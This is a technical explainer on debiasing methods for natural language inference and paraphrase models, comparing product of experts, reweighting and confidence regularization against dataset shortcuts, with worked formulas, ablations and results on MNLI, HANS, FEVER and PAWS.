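Reweighting and focal loss each shrink an example's pull by a factor that stays fixed throughout training. With the product of experts, the factor also depends on the main model. In the first two rows, it is 1 / (1 + 7p(y)), which falls from 0.30 to 0.15 as the main model improves. These examples therefore have a stronger pull under the product of experts than under reweighting at the start of training, and a weaker one by the end.

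The product of experts is also the only method in the table that can raise an example's pull on the main model above its ordinary level, which it does when the bias-only model is confidently wrong. Sanh, Wolf and colleagues (2020) point out in *Learning from others' mistakes* that such examples keep changing the main model even after it classifies them correctly, because it still has to offset the bias-only model's error. This is one way the changed objective does harm. Training fits the product of the two models to the data, but the main model is used alone at test time, when any correction it has learned for the bias-only model's errors can make its own predictions worse.

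Smaller gradients also slow training. He et al. found that their debiased models converged slowly, so they trained BERT for eight epochs instead of four and the weaker models for 80 instead of 30. Extra epochs can make up for an example's small gradient, but not if the gradient has vanished.

Researchers still use down-weighting, now for models that reason in text. *Mitigating Shortcut Reasoning in Language Models* (2026) uses each training example's gradients to compute a shortcut score S, which depends partly on how much of the gradient comes from the answer instead of the reasoning. It then multiplies the example's influence by exp(−λS), where λ sets the strength of the down-weighting. This weight never reaches zero, but the model learns less from examples with high scores.

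### A planted shortcut

He and colleagues studied the loss under controlled conditions by adding a shortcut to SNLI. They began each hypothesis with a label name followed by "and". In the training data, the named label was correct at a chosen rate and random otherwise. In the test data, it was always random.

With ordinary training, accuracy held up well until the rate passed 0.6. At a rate of 0.9, it was about 20 points lower than without the cue. The product of experts, which used a hypothesis-only model as its bias-only model, lost at most about 5 points, though it started from a slightly lower accuracy.

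He and colleagues compared this with a best case, in which the bias-only model gives the correct label a probability of 1 wherever the cue was planted to be right and gives every label equal probability elsewhere. The product of experts then amounts to deleting the first group of examples and training normally on the rest. No real classifier could do this from the cue alone, because a cue planted to be right looks the same as a random one that happens to match the label. But the researchers knew which examples were which, so they could delete the first group directly.

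Models trained this way saw only examples where the cue was random, so they can't have learned it. They did far better than ordinary models but still lost some accuracy at high rates, which He et al. attribute to having fewer training examples. At a rate of 0.9, about 55,000 of SNLI's 549,000 training pairs remain. The product of experts with the hypothesis-only model did worse than this best case because the hypothesis-only model had learned useful features of the hypothesis as well as the cue, and the main model could not fully learn those features.

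At a rate of 1, when the cue matches the label in every training example, every method fails. Nothing in the data leads an ordinary model to use the meaning of the sentences instead of the cue, and a debiased model gets no gradient. He and colleagues conclude that only new or altered data would help.

Sanh and colleagues ran a similar test with 20,000 MNLI examples. The product of experts did better than ordinary training once the cue was right at least 60% of the time, but its accuracy also dropped as the cue neared 100% reliability. They call this a "few-shot regime" because the cue is wrong in so few examples (2,000 at 90%).

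Which examples are lost matters more than how many. The best-case models stayed above the debiased ones, so even with a tenth of SNLI they lost only a few points. When He and colleagues deleted the pairs that the hypothesis-only model classified correctly, BERT's accuracy on SNLI fell from 90.8% to 71.2%. The hypothesis-only model is right on only 62% of test pairs, so the deletion probably left many more than 55,000 training pairs. The best-case models had a fair sample of SNLI because He and colleagues had planted their cue at random. The pairs that a hypothesis-only model gets wrong are a distorted sample, in which "not" tends to signal a label other than contradiction.

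Clark and colleagues' synthetic MNLI test with an added token gives a rough estimate of the lost signal. When the token was random at test time, their recurrent model scored 76.3% with the product of experts, 2.7 points less than when it was trained on random tokens. Giving up the token can't explain this gap, because the token was useless on that test. But lost signal probably explains only part of the gap, because the product-of-experts model still relied somewhat on the token, scoring five points higher when the token was informative.

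### What the down-weighted examples could have taught

A high bias weight doesn't mean that the main model would have used the shortcut. Amirkhani and Pilehvar (2021), in *Don't Discard All the Biased Instances*, tested how often an ordinary BERT and a bias-only model rely on the same words. They took examples that both models classified correctly, deleted one word at a time and measured how far each model's score for the correct label fell. Two annotators checked 1,000 examples, and their judgements agreed closely with the automatic comparison.

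On MNLI, BERT and the bias-only model relied on clearly different words in 32% of these examples. On FEVER, the share was about a third when the bias-only model saw only the claim, and close to half when it was a very small version of BERT. In one sentence pair, the bias-only model predicted contradiction mostly from "never", while BERT also used "worked" in the premise and the whole phrase "never worked". Differences were most common when the first sentence supported the second. In contradictions, BERT mostly used the same clues as the bias-only model.

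Amirkhani and Pilehvar conclude that down-weighting such examples wastes training data. They acknowledge that BERT may have been using a different shortcut on some of them. They show that the method discards usable examples, but they didn't retrain BERT with these examples at full weight, so they didn't measure how much this lowers accuracy.

In *End-to-End Self-Debiasing Framework for Robust NLU Training*, Ghaddar, Langlais and colleagues (2021) use a small classifier attached to BERT's third layer as the bias-only model, and they reduce an example's weight only if β exceeds 0.8. They normally train the bias-only model less on examples that are hard for the main model. When they removed this limit, the bias-only model became more confident, and the share of training examples with reduced weight rose from 18% to 23% on MNLI and from 16% to 28% on FEVER. In-distribution accuracy fell from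 83.2% to 81.5% on MNLI and from 86.9% to 83.9% on FEVER.

The extra down-weighting didn't make BERT more robust either, as accuracy fell from 71.2% to 64.6% on HANS and from 63.8% to 60.3% on FEVER-Symmetric. The extra down-weighting therefore seems wasteful, although the more confident bias-only model may also have chosen worse examples to down-weight.

Results on paraphrase identification suggest that both causes are at work. In Utama and colleagues' experiments, a bias-only model based on word overlap gave the correct label a probability above 0.8 in 53% of QQP's training examples, compared with 12% of MNLI's. The product of experts lowered BERT's accuracy on QQP duplicates from 88.4% to 80.8%, a large loss, as one would expect when over half the data counts for little. But accuracy on non-duplicates rose from 92.5% to 93.5%. A smaller training set alone would not obviously cause this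 rise, so the model had probably also become more inclined to answer "non-duplicate".

Sanh and colleagues saw a more extreme drop when they used small pretrained language models as bias-only models. BERT's MNLI accuracy fell from 84.5% to 81.4% when the bias-only model had 4 million parameters, and to 28% when it had 41 million. In the second case, BERT got 97% of the non-entailment pairs in HANS right but only 3% of the entailment pairs. Sanh and colleagues explain that a stronger bias-only model is more often both confident and correct, which leaves smaller gradients for the main model. That can't be the whole explanation, because always predicting the most common label would score 35%. To do worse, BERT must have learned to contradict the bias-only model, mainly from the examples that model got wrong.

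### Adding the bias-only model back

Utama and colleagues trained a BERT model on MNLI with the product of experts to avoid the word-overlap shortcut. They found that the resulting drop in MNLI accuracy came largely from the biased examples. When they recombined the main model with the bias-only model at test time, MNLI accuracy returned to the level of ordinary BERT, but performance on HANS became poor again. They don't give figures for this test, so it is unclear how complete the recovery was.

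They argue that the main model got little training signal from the biased examples, so it never learned to solve them, and that the bias-only model makes up for this when the two are combined. But the changed objective predicts the same result, even if the main model has learned everything it could without the shortcut. Training fitted the product of the two models to MNLI, so the product should do well on MNLI and badly wherever the shortcut fails. The test shows that the bias-only model can restore the lost accuracy, but not whether the main model lacks only the shortcut or also failed to learn another way to solve the biased examples.

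Restoring some of the weight of biased examples during training recovers part of the lost accuracy. Utama, Moosavi and Gurevych (2020), in *Towards Debiasing NLU Models from Unknown Biases*, used a BERT model trained on only 2,000 MNLI examples as the bias-only model. Training with product of experts then gave 80.7% accuracy on MNLI, 3.8 points below ordinary BERT. To restore weight to the biased examples, they gradually flattened the bias-only model's output during training by raising its probabilities to a power that fell from 1 to 0.8. MNLI accuracy rose to 81.9%, but HANS accuracy fell from 68.5% to 66.8%.

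They also tried lower final powers, this time with reweighting on QQP. The lower the final power, the worse BERT did on PAWS. At a final power of zero, where biased examples count as much as any others by the end of training, its PAWS performance fell to the level of ordinary BERT. Late exposure to these examples was enough for it to learn the shortcut again.

Sanh and colleagues restored some of the signal by adding the ordinary loss, at a weight of 0.3, to the product-of-experts loss. This raised MNLI accuracy from 81.4% to 83.3% but lowered accuracy on the non-entailment pairs in HANS from 56.4% to 41.4%. In both studies, giving biased examples more weight recovered some MNLI accuracy, but with ordinary hard labels as the target, it also made BERT rely more on the shortcut.

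## How does confidence regularization work?

Confidence regularization also gives biased examples full weight, but with softened labels in place of hard ones.

### The procedure

Utama and colleagues train three models and keep only the last:

1. **Train a bias-only model** on the shortcut features. For word overlap, it receives a few handcrafted features. For clues in MNLI's hypotheses, it is a small recurrent network that reads only the hypothesis.
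2. **Train a teacher.** This is an ordinary BERT-base model that learns from the hard labels of the full training set. It then gives each label j of each training example a probability t(j).
3. **Compute β for each training example.** As before, β is the probability that the bias-only model gives to the correct label.
4. **Flatten the teacher's output.** Raise each probability to the power 1 − β and rescale the results to sum to one.
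5. **Train a student** on the flattened probabilities. The student is a new BERT-base model, and it makes the predictions at test time.

If s(j) is the flattened probability of label j, and p(j) is the student's own probability for it, then

s(j) = t(j)^(1−β) / Σₖ t(k)^(1−β),  loss = −Σⱼ s(j) · log p(j)

The targets s(j) stay the same throughout the student's training, so Utama and colleagues compute them once beforehand.

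The correct label does not appear in the student's loss. It affects the student only through β and through what the teacher learned from it, so the student also learns the teacher's mistakes. Suppose word overlap leads the teacher to give entailment a probability of 0.90 when the correct label is neutral. The same overlap probably misleads the bias-only model, so β is low. If β is 0.1, the target still gives entailment 0.87, and the student learns the mistake caused by the shortcut almost unchanged. Such cases may be rare, since neural networks often classify nearly all their training examples correctly by the end of training, but Utama and colleagues don't report how often their teachers were wrong.

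### A separate temperature for each example

Raising probabilities to the power 1 − β is equivalent to using a softmax temperature of 1/(1 − β), so each example has its own temperature. The table shows the result for a teacher output of (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), with the correct label first. The last column gives the initial pull on the correct label, discussed below.

| β | Temperature | Target for the student | Initial pull |
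|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.1 | (0.87, 0.10, 0.03) | 0.54 |
| 0.33 | 1.5 | (0.78, 0.16, 0.06) | 0.45 |
| 0.5 | 2 | (0.69, 0.21, 0.10) | 0.36 |
| 0.8 | 5 | (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) | 0.15 |
| 0.95 | 20 | (0.37, 0.33, 0.30) | 0.04 |

At β = 0 the target is the teacher's output, and as β approaches 1 the target approaches equal probabilities for all labels. Raising β shrinks the ratios between the labels' probabilities, but the labels keep their order as long as β is below 1, so the teacher's top label is also the target's top label. In the example above, the teacher assigns the first label about 11 times the probability of the second, and at β = 0.8 the target assigns it only 1.6 times the probability.

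*The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) proves some general properties of temperature that apply to each of these targets. Raising the temperature increases the output's entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The flattened distribution is also closer to the original, by a standard measure, than any other distribution with the same entropy. Step 4 therefore adds uncertainty while otherwise changing the teacher's output as little as possible.

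A bias-only model that has learned nothing still softens the targets. With three labels it gives each a probability of 1/3, so β is 0.33 and a teacher confidence of 0.90 becomes 0.78. With two labels, as in paraphrase identification, β is 0.5 and the temperature is 2. Examples unrelated to the shortcut therefore get softer targets. *Enhancing the QA Model through a Multi-domain Debiasing Framework* (2026), which applies confidence regularization to question answering, sets the bias weight to zero whenever the bias-only model's prediction is wrong. This leaves the teacher's output unchanged for those examples, but a bias-only model that favours the correct answer only slightly still softens the target.

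The temperature also has a more lasting effect than in ordinary distillation. Hinton and colleagues apply the same high temperature to the teacher and the student during training, then set the student's temperature back to 1. If a student matched the target (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) at a temperature of 5, its output at a temperature of 1 would be (0.90, 0.08, 0.02), the same as the teacher's. Confidence regularization flattens only the teacher's output, so the student has to learn to produce the flattened probabilities at a temperature of 1. It doesn't receive β as an input during training or at test time, so it has to predict the right level of confidence from the sentences.

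### How the shortcut loses strength

Confidence regularization weakens a shortcut even though every target keeps the teacher's top label, because β depends on the correct label. β is high when the shortcut points to the correct label, which makes the target soft, and low when the shortcut points to a wrong label, which keeps the target sharp.

Suppose a cue appears in many sentence pairs, 80% of which are entailments. Whenever the cue appears, the bias-only model gives entailment a probability of 0.8 and each other label 0.1. Among these pairs, β is therefore 0.8 for the entailments and 0.1 for the rest. For every pair, the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.98 and each other label 0.01.

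For a pair that agrees with the cue, the target for entailment falls from 0.98 to 0.56. For a pair that contradicts it, the target for the correct label falls only to 0.97, and entailment gets less than 0.02. The average target for entailment, given the cue, is then

0.8 × 0.56 + 0.2 × 0.02 ≈ 0.45

Without the scaling, the average would be 0.79. A model that used only the cue would minimise its loss by predicting the scaled average, so the cue has become a much weaker sign of entailment. To get a lower loss, the student has to tell the two groups of pairs apart, which requires information other than the cue.

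Research on self-distillation gives some support to this reasoning about averages. *Understanding Self-Distillation and Partial Label Learning in Multi-Class Classification with Label Noise* (Jeong and Chung, 2024) analyses a simplified student with fixed features and a trainable output layer, and finds that its predictions are approximately averages of the labels of examples with similar features. *Prediction-Only Distillation in Linear and Logistic Regression* (2026) applies this result to mislabeled data. Correctly labeled neighbours can correct a student's prediction on a mislabeled example, while mislabeled neighbours lower its confidence on correctly labeled ones. Neither analysis deals with shortcuts. Jeong and Chung assume that similarity depends on the examples' true classes, so their result applies to shortcuts only if examples that share a cue also have similar features.

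The table uses the same invented numbers to compare confidence regularization with other methods. It gives the probability of entailment that a model would learn if it saw only the cue. A model that ignored the cue would give each of the three labels a probability of about 0.33.

| Training method | Probability of entailment given the cue |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.80 |
| Self-distillation without scaling | 0.79 |
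| Reweighting | 0.47 |
| Confidence regularization | 0.45 |
| Product of experts | 0.33 |
| Focal loss, γ = 2 | 0.16 |

Confidence regularization weakens this cue about as much as reweighting does, but doesn't neutralise it. If the contradicting pairs are split evenly between the other two labels, each of those gets an average target of 0.28, so entailment is still the best guess. A student with only this cue would answer "entailment", which is right 80% of the time on in-distribution data. Given the same cue, a student trained with the product of experts would not favour any label. Some of the accuracy that confidence regularization preserves could therefore come from the shortcut.

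The result also depends on the teacher's confidence. If the teacher assigns each correct label a probability of 99.9% instead of 98%, the average target for entailment rises from 0.45 to 0.56. A teacher that has become more confident through longer training therefore leaves more of the shortcut in place, even though every β is unchanged.

Utama and colleagues argue that softening the targets brings the student closer to the "true conditional distribution of the labels" for inputs that contain the shortcut. In the example, entailment's true share in the training data is 80%, and the scaling moves the average target away from it. Their argument makes more sense if the true distribution is the one outside the dataset, where the shortcut may not help predict the label. But the scaling uses no information about that distribution, since the value of 0.45 follows from the formula and the confidence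 of the two models.

Without the scaling step, little in the training would make the student rely less on the shortcut than its teacher does. In *Do Students Debias Like Teachers?*, Cheng, Agarwal and Amiri (2025) compared models trained with and without ordinary distillation on MNLI, QQP and two image datasets, using nine training methods, eight of them designed for debiasing. On average, distillation improved in-distribution performance but left out-of-distribution performance almost unchanged. It also tended to make the models more confident, whereas confidence regularization is meant to make them less so. Many of the teachers were larger than their students, so this is not a direct test of self-distillation.

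### Do biased examples still provide enough incentive?

The gradients only partly support the claim by Utama and colleagues that their method, unlike the product of experts, gives the model "enough incentive to learn from all of the training examples".

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) shows that, for any target distribution, the pull on a label's score equals the target probability minus the model's current probability. If the teacher outputs (0.90, 0.08, 0.02) and β = 0.8, the target for the correct label is 0.48. An undecided student gives that label 0.33, so the initial pull is 0.15. This is far below the 0.67 of ordinary training and falls between the 0.13 of reweighting and the 0.20 of the product of experts. The student also has little to gain from matching the target, since a perfect match would only lower its loss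 from 1.10 to 1.05.

So flattening a target also reduces an example's influence, although its formal weight remains 1. Furlanello and colleagues had already noted a similar effect in ordinary self-distillation, where the teacher's confidence in the correct label acts partly like a weight on the example. *Improving QA Generalization by Concurrent Modeling of Multiple Biases* (2020), which extends the scaling formula to several shortcuts at once, says that weighting the loss directly has a stronger effect than scaling the teacher. With the teacher output used here, however, reweighting and confidence regularization give similar pulls at the start of training. For the five values of β in the first table, the initial pulls under reweighting are 0.60, 0.44, 0.33, 0.13 and 0.03.

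A more confident teacher makes the claim more plausible. With β still at 0.8, the initial pull is 0.22 if the teacher is 98% sure of the correct label and 0.36 if it is 99.9% sure. The second figure is well above the pull under the product of experts. But a more confident teacher also leaves the shortcut stronger, as the average targets showed.

The methods differ more clearly in their targets. Under ordinary training, reweighting and the product of experts, a biased example always pushes the correct label's probability up, even if only weakly. Confidence regularization reverses this push once the student's probability for the correct label exceeds the target. If the student gives the correct label 0.8 when the target is 0.48, the push is −0.32, so the example has a considerable effect on training and makes the student less confident.

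This also suggests how the method could preserve accuracy despite the small initial pull. Accuracy depends only on which label gets the highest probability, so (0.48, 0.30, 0.22) is enough for a correct answer. The student has to produce this ranking by itself during training, as it will at test time. Under the product of experts, the bias-only model can supply the correct answer during training while the main model gives the labels equal probabilities or even slightly favors a wrong one.

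This can fail when β is very high. In a task with two labels, a teacher confidence of 0.98 becomes 0.69 at β = 0.8 and 0.55 at β = 0.95. A student that slightly misses such a target can easily predict the other label. Utama and colleagues acknowledge the problem for QQP, where the bias-only model is confident and correct on more than half of the training examples. They suggest that most of the resulting targets are nearly uniform and may not provide enough signal.

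### Other ways to make a model less confident

Confidence regularization resembles two older techniques that make models less confident but take no account of shortcuts. One is label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced to prevent image classifiers from becoming too confident. It takes a small share ε of the probability from the correct label and spreads it evenly over all K labels:

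target for the correct label = 1 − ε + ε/K,  target for every other label = ε/K

With three labels and their setting of ε = 0.1, every example gets a target of 0.93 for the correct label and 0.03 for each of the others. In the invented example with the cue, the average target for entailment is then 0.75, only slightly below the original 0.80. Lowering that average to 0.45 would require ε = 0.75, which would reduce the correct label's target to 0.50 in every example, including those that contradict the cue. Confidence regularization reaches the same average while keeping the correct label's target at 0.97 in the contradicting examples.

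The other technique is a confidence penalty, which Pereyra, Tucker and colleagues (2017) tested in *Regularizing Neural Networks by Penalizing Confident Output Distributions*. It keeps the hard label and subtracts the entropy H of the model's output from the loss:

loss = −log p(y) − λ · H(p)

The confidence penalty of Pereyra and colleagues lowers the loss for uncertain predictions. The entropy penalty in the learned-mixin works in the opposite direction. Pereyra and colleagues use the same strength λ for all examples and tune it for each task, settling on 0.1 for one image dataset, 2.0 for language modelling and 2.5 for translation. A uniform penalty discourages confidence equally on examples that follow the shortcut and examples that contradict it.

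Self-distillation already adapts the labels to each example. In *Self-Distillation as Instance-Specific Label Smoothing*, Zhang and Sabuncu (2020) point out that a teacher assigns lower confidence to ambiguous examples than to typical ones. In image experiments, they flattened the teacher's outputs with one temperature for the whole dataset and, as in confidence regularization, left the student's temperature at 1. Student accuracy rose with the teacher's temperature up to about 2.5, then levelled off. Applying the temperature only to the teacher also led to better calibration than applying it to both models.

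Softening all targets can therefore improve a student even when the softening has nothing to do with a shortcut. Utama and colleagues compared their full method with self-distillation at a temperature of 1, but not at a single higher temperature. The second comparison would separate the benefit of softening all targets from the benefit of softening those for biased examples more than the rest.

### What the method requires

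Like the earlier methods, confidence regularization in its original form works only for known shortcuts. It also requires two full training runs, one for the teacher and one for the student. Mendelson and Belinkov (2021) note in *Debiasing Methods in Natural Language Understanding Make Bias More Accessible* that the method is hard to train end to end, because the teacher must finish training before the student can start. The product of experts, by contrast, can train its two models together.

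The student may also need longer to train. When Mikula, Štefánik and colleagues (2023) applied confidence regularization to question answering in *Think Twice*, it converged about four times more slowly than ordinary training. The learned-mixin was about 3.5 times slower.

Utama and colleagues write that their method "does not require hyperparameters". The scaling formula has no strength setting to tune because β determines the exponent directly. This is an advantage over the learned-mixin, whose entropy penalty is hard to tune.

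However, this moves the tuning problem to the bias-only model. If its probability for the correct label rises from 0.8 to 0.95, the temperature rises from 5 to 20, even if its predicted labels stay the same. A bias-only model that can memorise its training sentences would give high values of β even to examples that the shortcut doesn't help with. In their follow-up on unknown shortcuts, Utama and colleagues avoid this by computing β only for training examples that the bias-only model has not seen. They also choose the size of its training sample and the number of epochs so that more than 90% of its predictions have a confidence above 0.9. Those choices affect how strongly the targets are flattened, so they are effectively hyperparameters.

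Mikula and colleagues had the same difficulty with question answering. They used BERT-base as the bias-only model and had to rescale its scores before using them for debiasing, and the best rescaling differed between shortcuts. Their results show that the formula works without tuning only when the bias-only model's confidence is already on a suitable scale. The results don't show that Utama and colleagues' original setup needed tuning, because BERT-base is a much stronger bias-only model than a classifier with a few overlap features.

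## Did confidence regularization keep accuracy and improve robustness?

In the original experiments, BERT trained with confidence regularization was as accurate as ordinary BERT on MNLI and slightly more accurate on FEVER. It also did better on the test sets built so that the targeted shortcuts fail. However, it lost accuracy on QQP and gained little on PAWS. Other groups have since reproduced some of the gains but not others.

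### The original experiments

Utama and colleagues fine-tuned BERT-base five times with each method. In each experiment, confidence regularization, the product of experts and the learned-mixin used the same bias-only model, so differences in their results come from how each method used it. On MNLI, the researchers debiased some models against word overlap and others against clues in the hypothesis. They tested each model only on the out-of-distribution set for the shortcut it was debiased against. The table gives accuracy in percent.

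| Shortcut | Evaluated on | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization | Product of experts | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | MNLI matched, development | 84.3 | 84.3 | 82.8 | 84.0 |
| | MNLI matched, test | 84.6 | 84.7 | 83.0 | 84.3 |
| | MNLI mismatched, development | 84.7 | 84.8 | 83.1 | 84.4 |
| | MNLI mismatched, test | 83.3 | 83.4 | 82.1 | 83.3 |
| | HANS | 61.1 | 69.1 | 69.2 | 64.9 |
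| Hypothesis | MNLI matched, development | 84.3 | 84.6 | 83.5 | 80.5 |
| | MNLI matched, test | 84.6 | 84.1 | 82.8 | 79.5 |
| | MNLI mismatched, development | 84.7 | 85.0 | 83.8 | 81.2 |
| | MNLI mismatched, test | 83.3 | 84.2 | 84.1 | 80.4 |
| | Hard subset, matched | 76.8 | 78.3 | 79.8 | 79.2 |
| | Hard subset, mismatched | 75.9 | 77.3 | 78.7 | 78.2 |
| Claim | FEVER, development | 85.8 | 86.4 | 83.3 | 83.1 |
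| | FEVER-Symmetric, version 1 | 57.9 | 60.5 | 61.7 | 60.4 |
| | FEVER-Symmetric, version 2 | 64.4 | 66.2 | 65.5 | 64.9 |
| Word overlap | QQP duplicates | 88.4 | 85.0 | 80.8 | 77.5 |
| | QQP non-duplicates | 92.5 | 91.5 | 93.5 | 91.9 |
| | PAWS duplicates | 96.9 | 91.0 | 71.0 | 69.7 |
| | PAWS non-duplicates | 9.8 | 19.8 | 49.9 | 51.7 |

The word-overlap experiment on MNLI gave the best result. Confidence regularization matched the product of experts on HANS without losing any MNLI accuracy. Its HANS scores also varied less between runs, with a standard deviation of 1.2 points compared with 2.6 for the product of experts. The eight-point gain on HANS is much too large to be due to chance.

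The gain was uneven. Accuracy rose from 52.7% to 66.5% on the subsequence pairs and from 57.9% to 67.2% on the constituent pairs, but only from 72.4% to 73.3% on the lexical-overlap pairs. Each group contains both entailments and non-entailments, and Utama and colleagues don't report the two separately. The small change on lexical overlap could therefore hide a gain on the non-entailments and a loss on the entailments, as happened when Clark and colleagues used reweighting.

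When the shortcut was clues in the hypothesis, confidence regularization gained about half as much on the hard subsets as the product of experts did. Its in-distribution accuracy was 0.3 points above ordinary BERT's on both development sets. On the official test sets, it scored 0.5 points lower on the matched set and 0.9 points higher on the mismatched one, but neither difference means much with one model per method. The average of the two test scores was 0.2 points higher than ordinary BERT's, so there is no sign that confidence regularization reduced in-distribution accuracy.

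On FEVER, the gain of 0.6 points is larger than the variation between runs (standard deviations of 0.1 and 0.2). The gains on FEVER-Symmetric are less certain because the test sets are small. *DBR* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) lists 712 pairs in each version, so the gains of 2.6 and 1.8 points amount to about 19 and 13 pairs. Schuster and colleagues' reweighting was slightly more robust than confidence regularization, at 61.7% and 66.5% on the two symmetric sets, but 0.9 points less accurate on FEVER.

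### How much came from distillation?

Confidence regularization combines self-distillation with scaling by β, and Utama and colleagues tested the two parts separately on MNLI and HANS.

| Training method | MNLI matched, development | HANS |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 84.3 | 61.1 |
| Self-distillation without scaling | 84.6 | 64.4 |
| Reweighting by the teacher's scaled probability | 84.7 | 65.3 |
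| Confidence regularization | 84.3 | 69.1 |

In the third row, the model trains on hard labels, and each example is weighted by the probability that the flattened teacher output gives to the correct label, divided by the sum of these probabilities over the batch. This reweighting is mild. If the teacher gives the correct label a probability of 0.98, the flattened probability is 0.56 for an example with β = 0.8 and 0.97 for one with β = 0.1, so the more biased example gets a little over half the weight of the other. Under Clark and colleagues' weights of 1 − β, it would get less than a quarter.

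The mild version raised HANS accuracy by 4.2 points with no loss on MNLI, whereas Clark and colleagues gained 6.8 points on HANS and lost 0.7 on MNLI. A limited gain in robustness may therefore be possible without distillation or a loss of in-distribution accuracy. But the weights also depend on the teacher, so this variant downweights examples that the teacher gets wrong. Some of these may be mislabeled, and downweighting them could help accuracy for reasons unrelated to the shortcut.

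Self-distillation alone accounts for 3.3 of the 8.0 points gained on HANS. It also raised MNLI accuracy by 0.3 points, but adding the scaling removed that gain. Confidence regularization therefore scored 4.7 points higher than a distilled model on HANS and 0.3 points lower on MNLI.

Ordinary BERT is the right baseline for deciding whether to replace an ordinary BERT model, and compared with it, the method did not lower in-distribution accuracy. But the distilled model better shows whether relying less on the shortcut lowers accuracy, because it differs from the method only in the scaling. Distillation also confounds the comparison with the product of experts, which did not use it. There is no distillation-only ablation for FEVER, so the 0.6-point gain there could also come from distillation.

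A 0.3-point drop in accuracy is about 29 of the 9,815 examples in the matched development set. In *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned BERT on MNLI 100 times and found accuracies between 83.6% and 84.8%. If the accuracies are normally distributed, that range implies a standard deviation of about 0.24 points. The difference between two five-run averages would then have a standard error of about 0.15 points, so the drop is about two standard errors and only borderline evidence of a real decline. The 4.7-point gain on HANS is much clearer.

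The ablation omits a useful control, softening the labels by the same amounts but on the wrong examples. Du, Manjunatha and colleagues (2021), in *Towards Interpreting and Mitigating Shortcut Learning Behavior of NLU Models*, ran this control on a close variant of the method that used the same scaling formula with a different measure of bias and gave the hard labels a fifth of the weight in the loss. When they shuffled the bias scores among the training examples, accuracy on HANS still rose from 52.2% to 55.3%, compared with 58.0% with the correct scores. On MNLI's hard subset, training with shuffled scores lowered accuracy from 75.4% to 73.7%, while the correct scores raised it to 77.1%.

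About half of the HANS gain in this variant thus came from softening unrelated to the shortcut, although this estimate is rough because each method had only three runs. HANS alone is a poor test of whether the scaling finds the right examples, and the hard subset is better evidence that it does.

### Calibration

Confidence regularization also made BERT's stated confidence more accurate on MNLI. Utama and colleagues report these expected calibration errors, in percentage points:

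| Development set | Ordinary BERT | Confidence regularization | Product of experts | Learned-mixin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNLI matched | 9.0 | 5.4 | 7.7 | 9.9 |
| MNLI mismatched | 8.5 | 5.6 | 7.6 | 9.5 |

Better calibration is useful to anyone who relies on the model's confidence to decide when to trust it, but it is weaker evidence about shortcuts. Ordinary BERT tends to be overconfident, so almost any moderate softening of the labels should reduce calibration error, and the calibration results don't include self-distillation without scaling. Using a suitable temperature after training to lower the confidence of every prediction could also improve calibration, without changing any answers.

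The HANS results are more relevant to shortcuts. On the subsequence pairs labeled non-entailment, the debiased model was less confident than ordinary BERT, and its more confident predictions were more often correct. The method aims for this behaviour, but Utama and colleagues show it only in a histogram and report no calibration error for HANS.

### Paraphrase identification

QQP is the clear exception to the claim that confidence regularization preserves accuracy. The method lowered accuracy by 3.4 points on duplicates and 1.0 point on non-duplicates. About 37% of QQP's pairs are duplicates, so overall in-distribution accuracy fell from 91.0% to 89.1%. The product of experts lost more on duplicates but gained on the more common non-duplicates, so its overall accuracy was almost the same, at 88.8%.

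On PAWS, confidence regularization raised accuracy on the non-duplicates by 10 points, and the product of experts raised it by 40. Confidence regularization also lowered accuracy on the duplicates by 5.9 points, even though Utama and colleagues say that their method found a balance point, beyond which non-duplicate accuracy could not rise without lowering duplicate accuracy. The product of experts lost more on the duplicates, but its ratio of gain to loss was similar. Confidence regularization gained 1.7 points on the non-duplicates for each point lost on the duplicates, and the product of experts gained 1.5.

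Neither debiasing method did well on PAWS as a whole. If 31% of the pairs are duplicates, overall accuracy was about 37% for ordinary BERT, 42% for confidence regularization and 56% for the product of experts, all below the 69% that labeling every pair a non-duplicate would get.

Utama and colleagues attribute the accuracy loss on QQP to its many biased examples, which leave most targets nearly uniform. A model using only the overlap features classified almost 80% of the training pairs correctly, and β was above 0.8 for 53% of them, against 12% in MNLI. This plausibly explains the lower accuracy, but not why the model still relied so heavily on word overlap, since nearly uniform targets also teach little about the shortcut.

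The way the scaling works is a better explanation for that. Suppose 80% of the high-overlap pairs are duplicates and the teacher gives every correct label 0.98. The scaled targets give "duplicate" a probability of 0.69 for the duplicates and 0.04 for the others, or 0.56 on average. A student that uses only the overlap will still answer "duplicate", whereas the product of experts would make it favor neither label. Almost every pair in PAWS has high overlap, so even a slight remaining bias toward "duplicate" can produce a wrong answer on most of the non-duplicates.

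Noisy labels are another possible cause of the accuracy loss. *Increasing Robustness to Spurious Correlations using Forgettable Examples* (2019) suggests this for its own debiasing method, which also lost accuracy on QQP. However, the same noise affects ordinary BERT, so it could explain the loss only if it harms debiased models more.

Adding examples that contradict the shortcut helped considerably. Utama and colleagues added 2,500 PAWS pairs to the QQP training set and tested on the remaining 10,000 or so. Confidence regularization reached 77.05% on PAWS, compared with 71.63% for ordinary BERT trained on the same data. The product of experts reached 93% on the non-duplicates, but its accuracy on the duplicates fell by up to 40%.

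The 2,500 pairs make up only 0.7% of the enlarged training set, so the share of examples with β above 0.8 stayed near 53%. The method became useful anyway, so that share can't be the main obstacle to doing well on PAWS. A few clear counterexamples were enough, perhaps because QQP has so few of its own. Utama and colleagues evaluated these models only on PAWS, so the effect on QQP accuracy is unknown.

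### Follow-up experiments by the same group

Utama and colleagues repeated the QQP experiment in their work on unknown shortcuts, reporting F1 scores instead of accuracy. On the PAWS non-duplicates, F1 was 17.6 for ordinary BERT, 30.9 for confidence regularization, 51.2 for reweighting and 61.2 for the product of experts. On the duplicates, all four scored between 48.7 and 50.3. F1 on the duplicates falls when a model wrongly labels non-duplicates as duplicates, so the product of experts no longer appears to do better on one label by doing worse on the other. By this measure, confidence regularization was the least effective of the three debiasing methods on PAWS.

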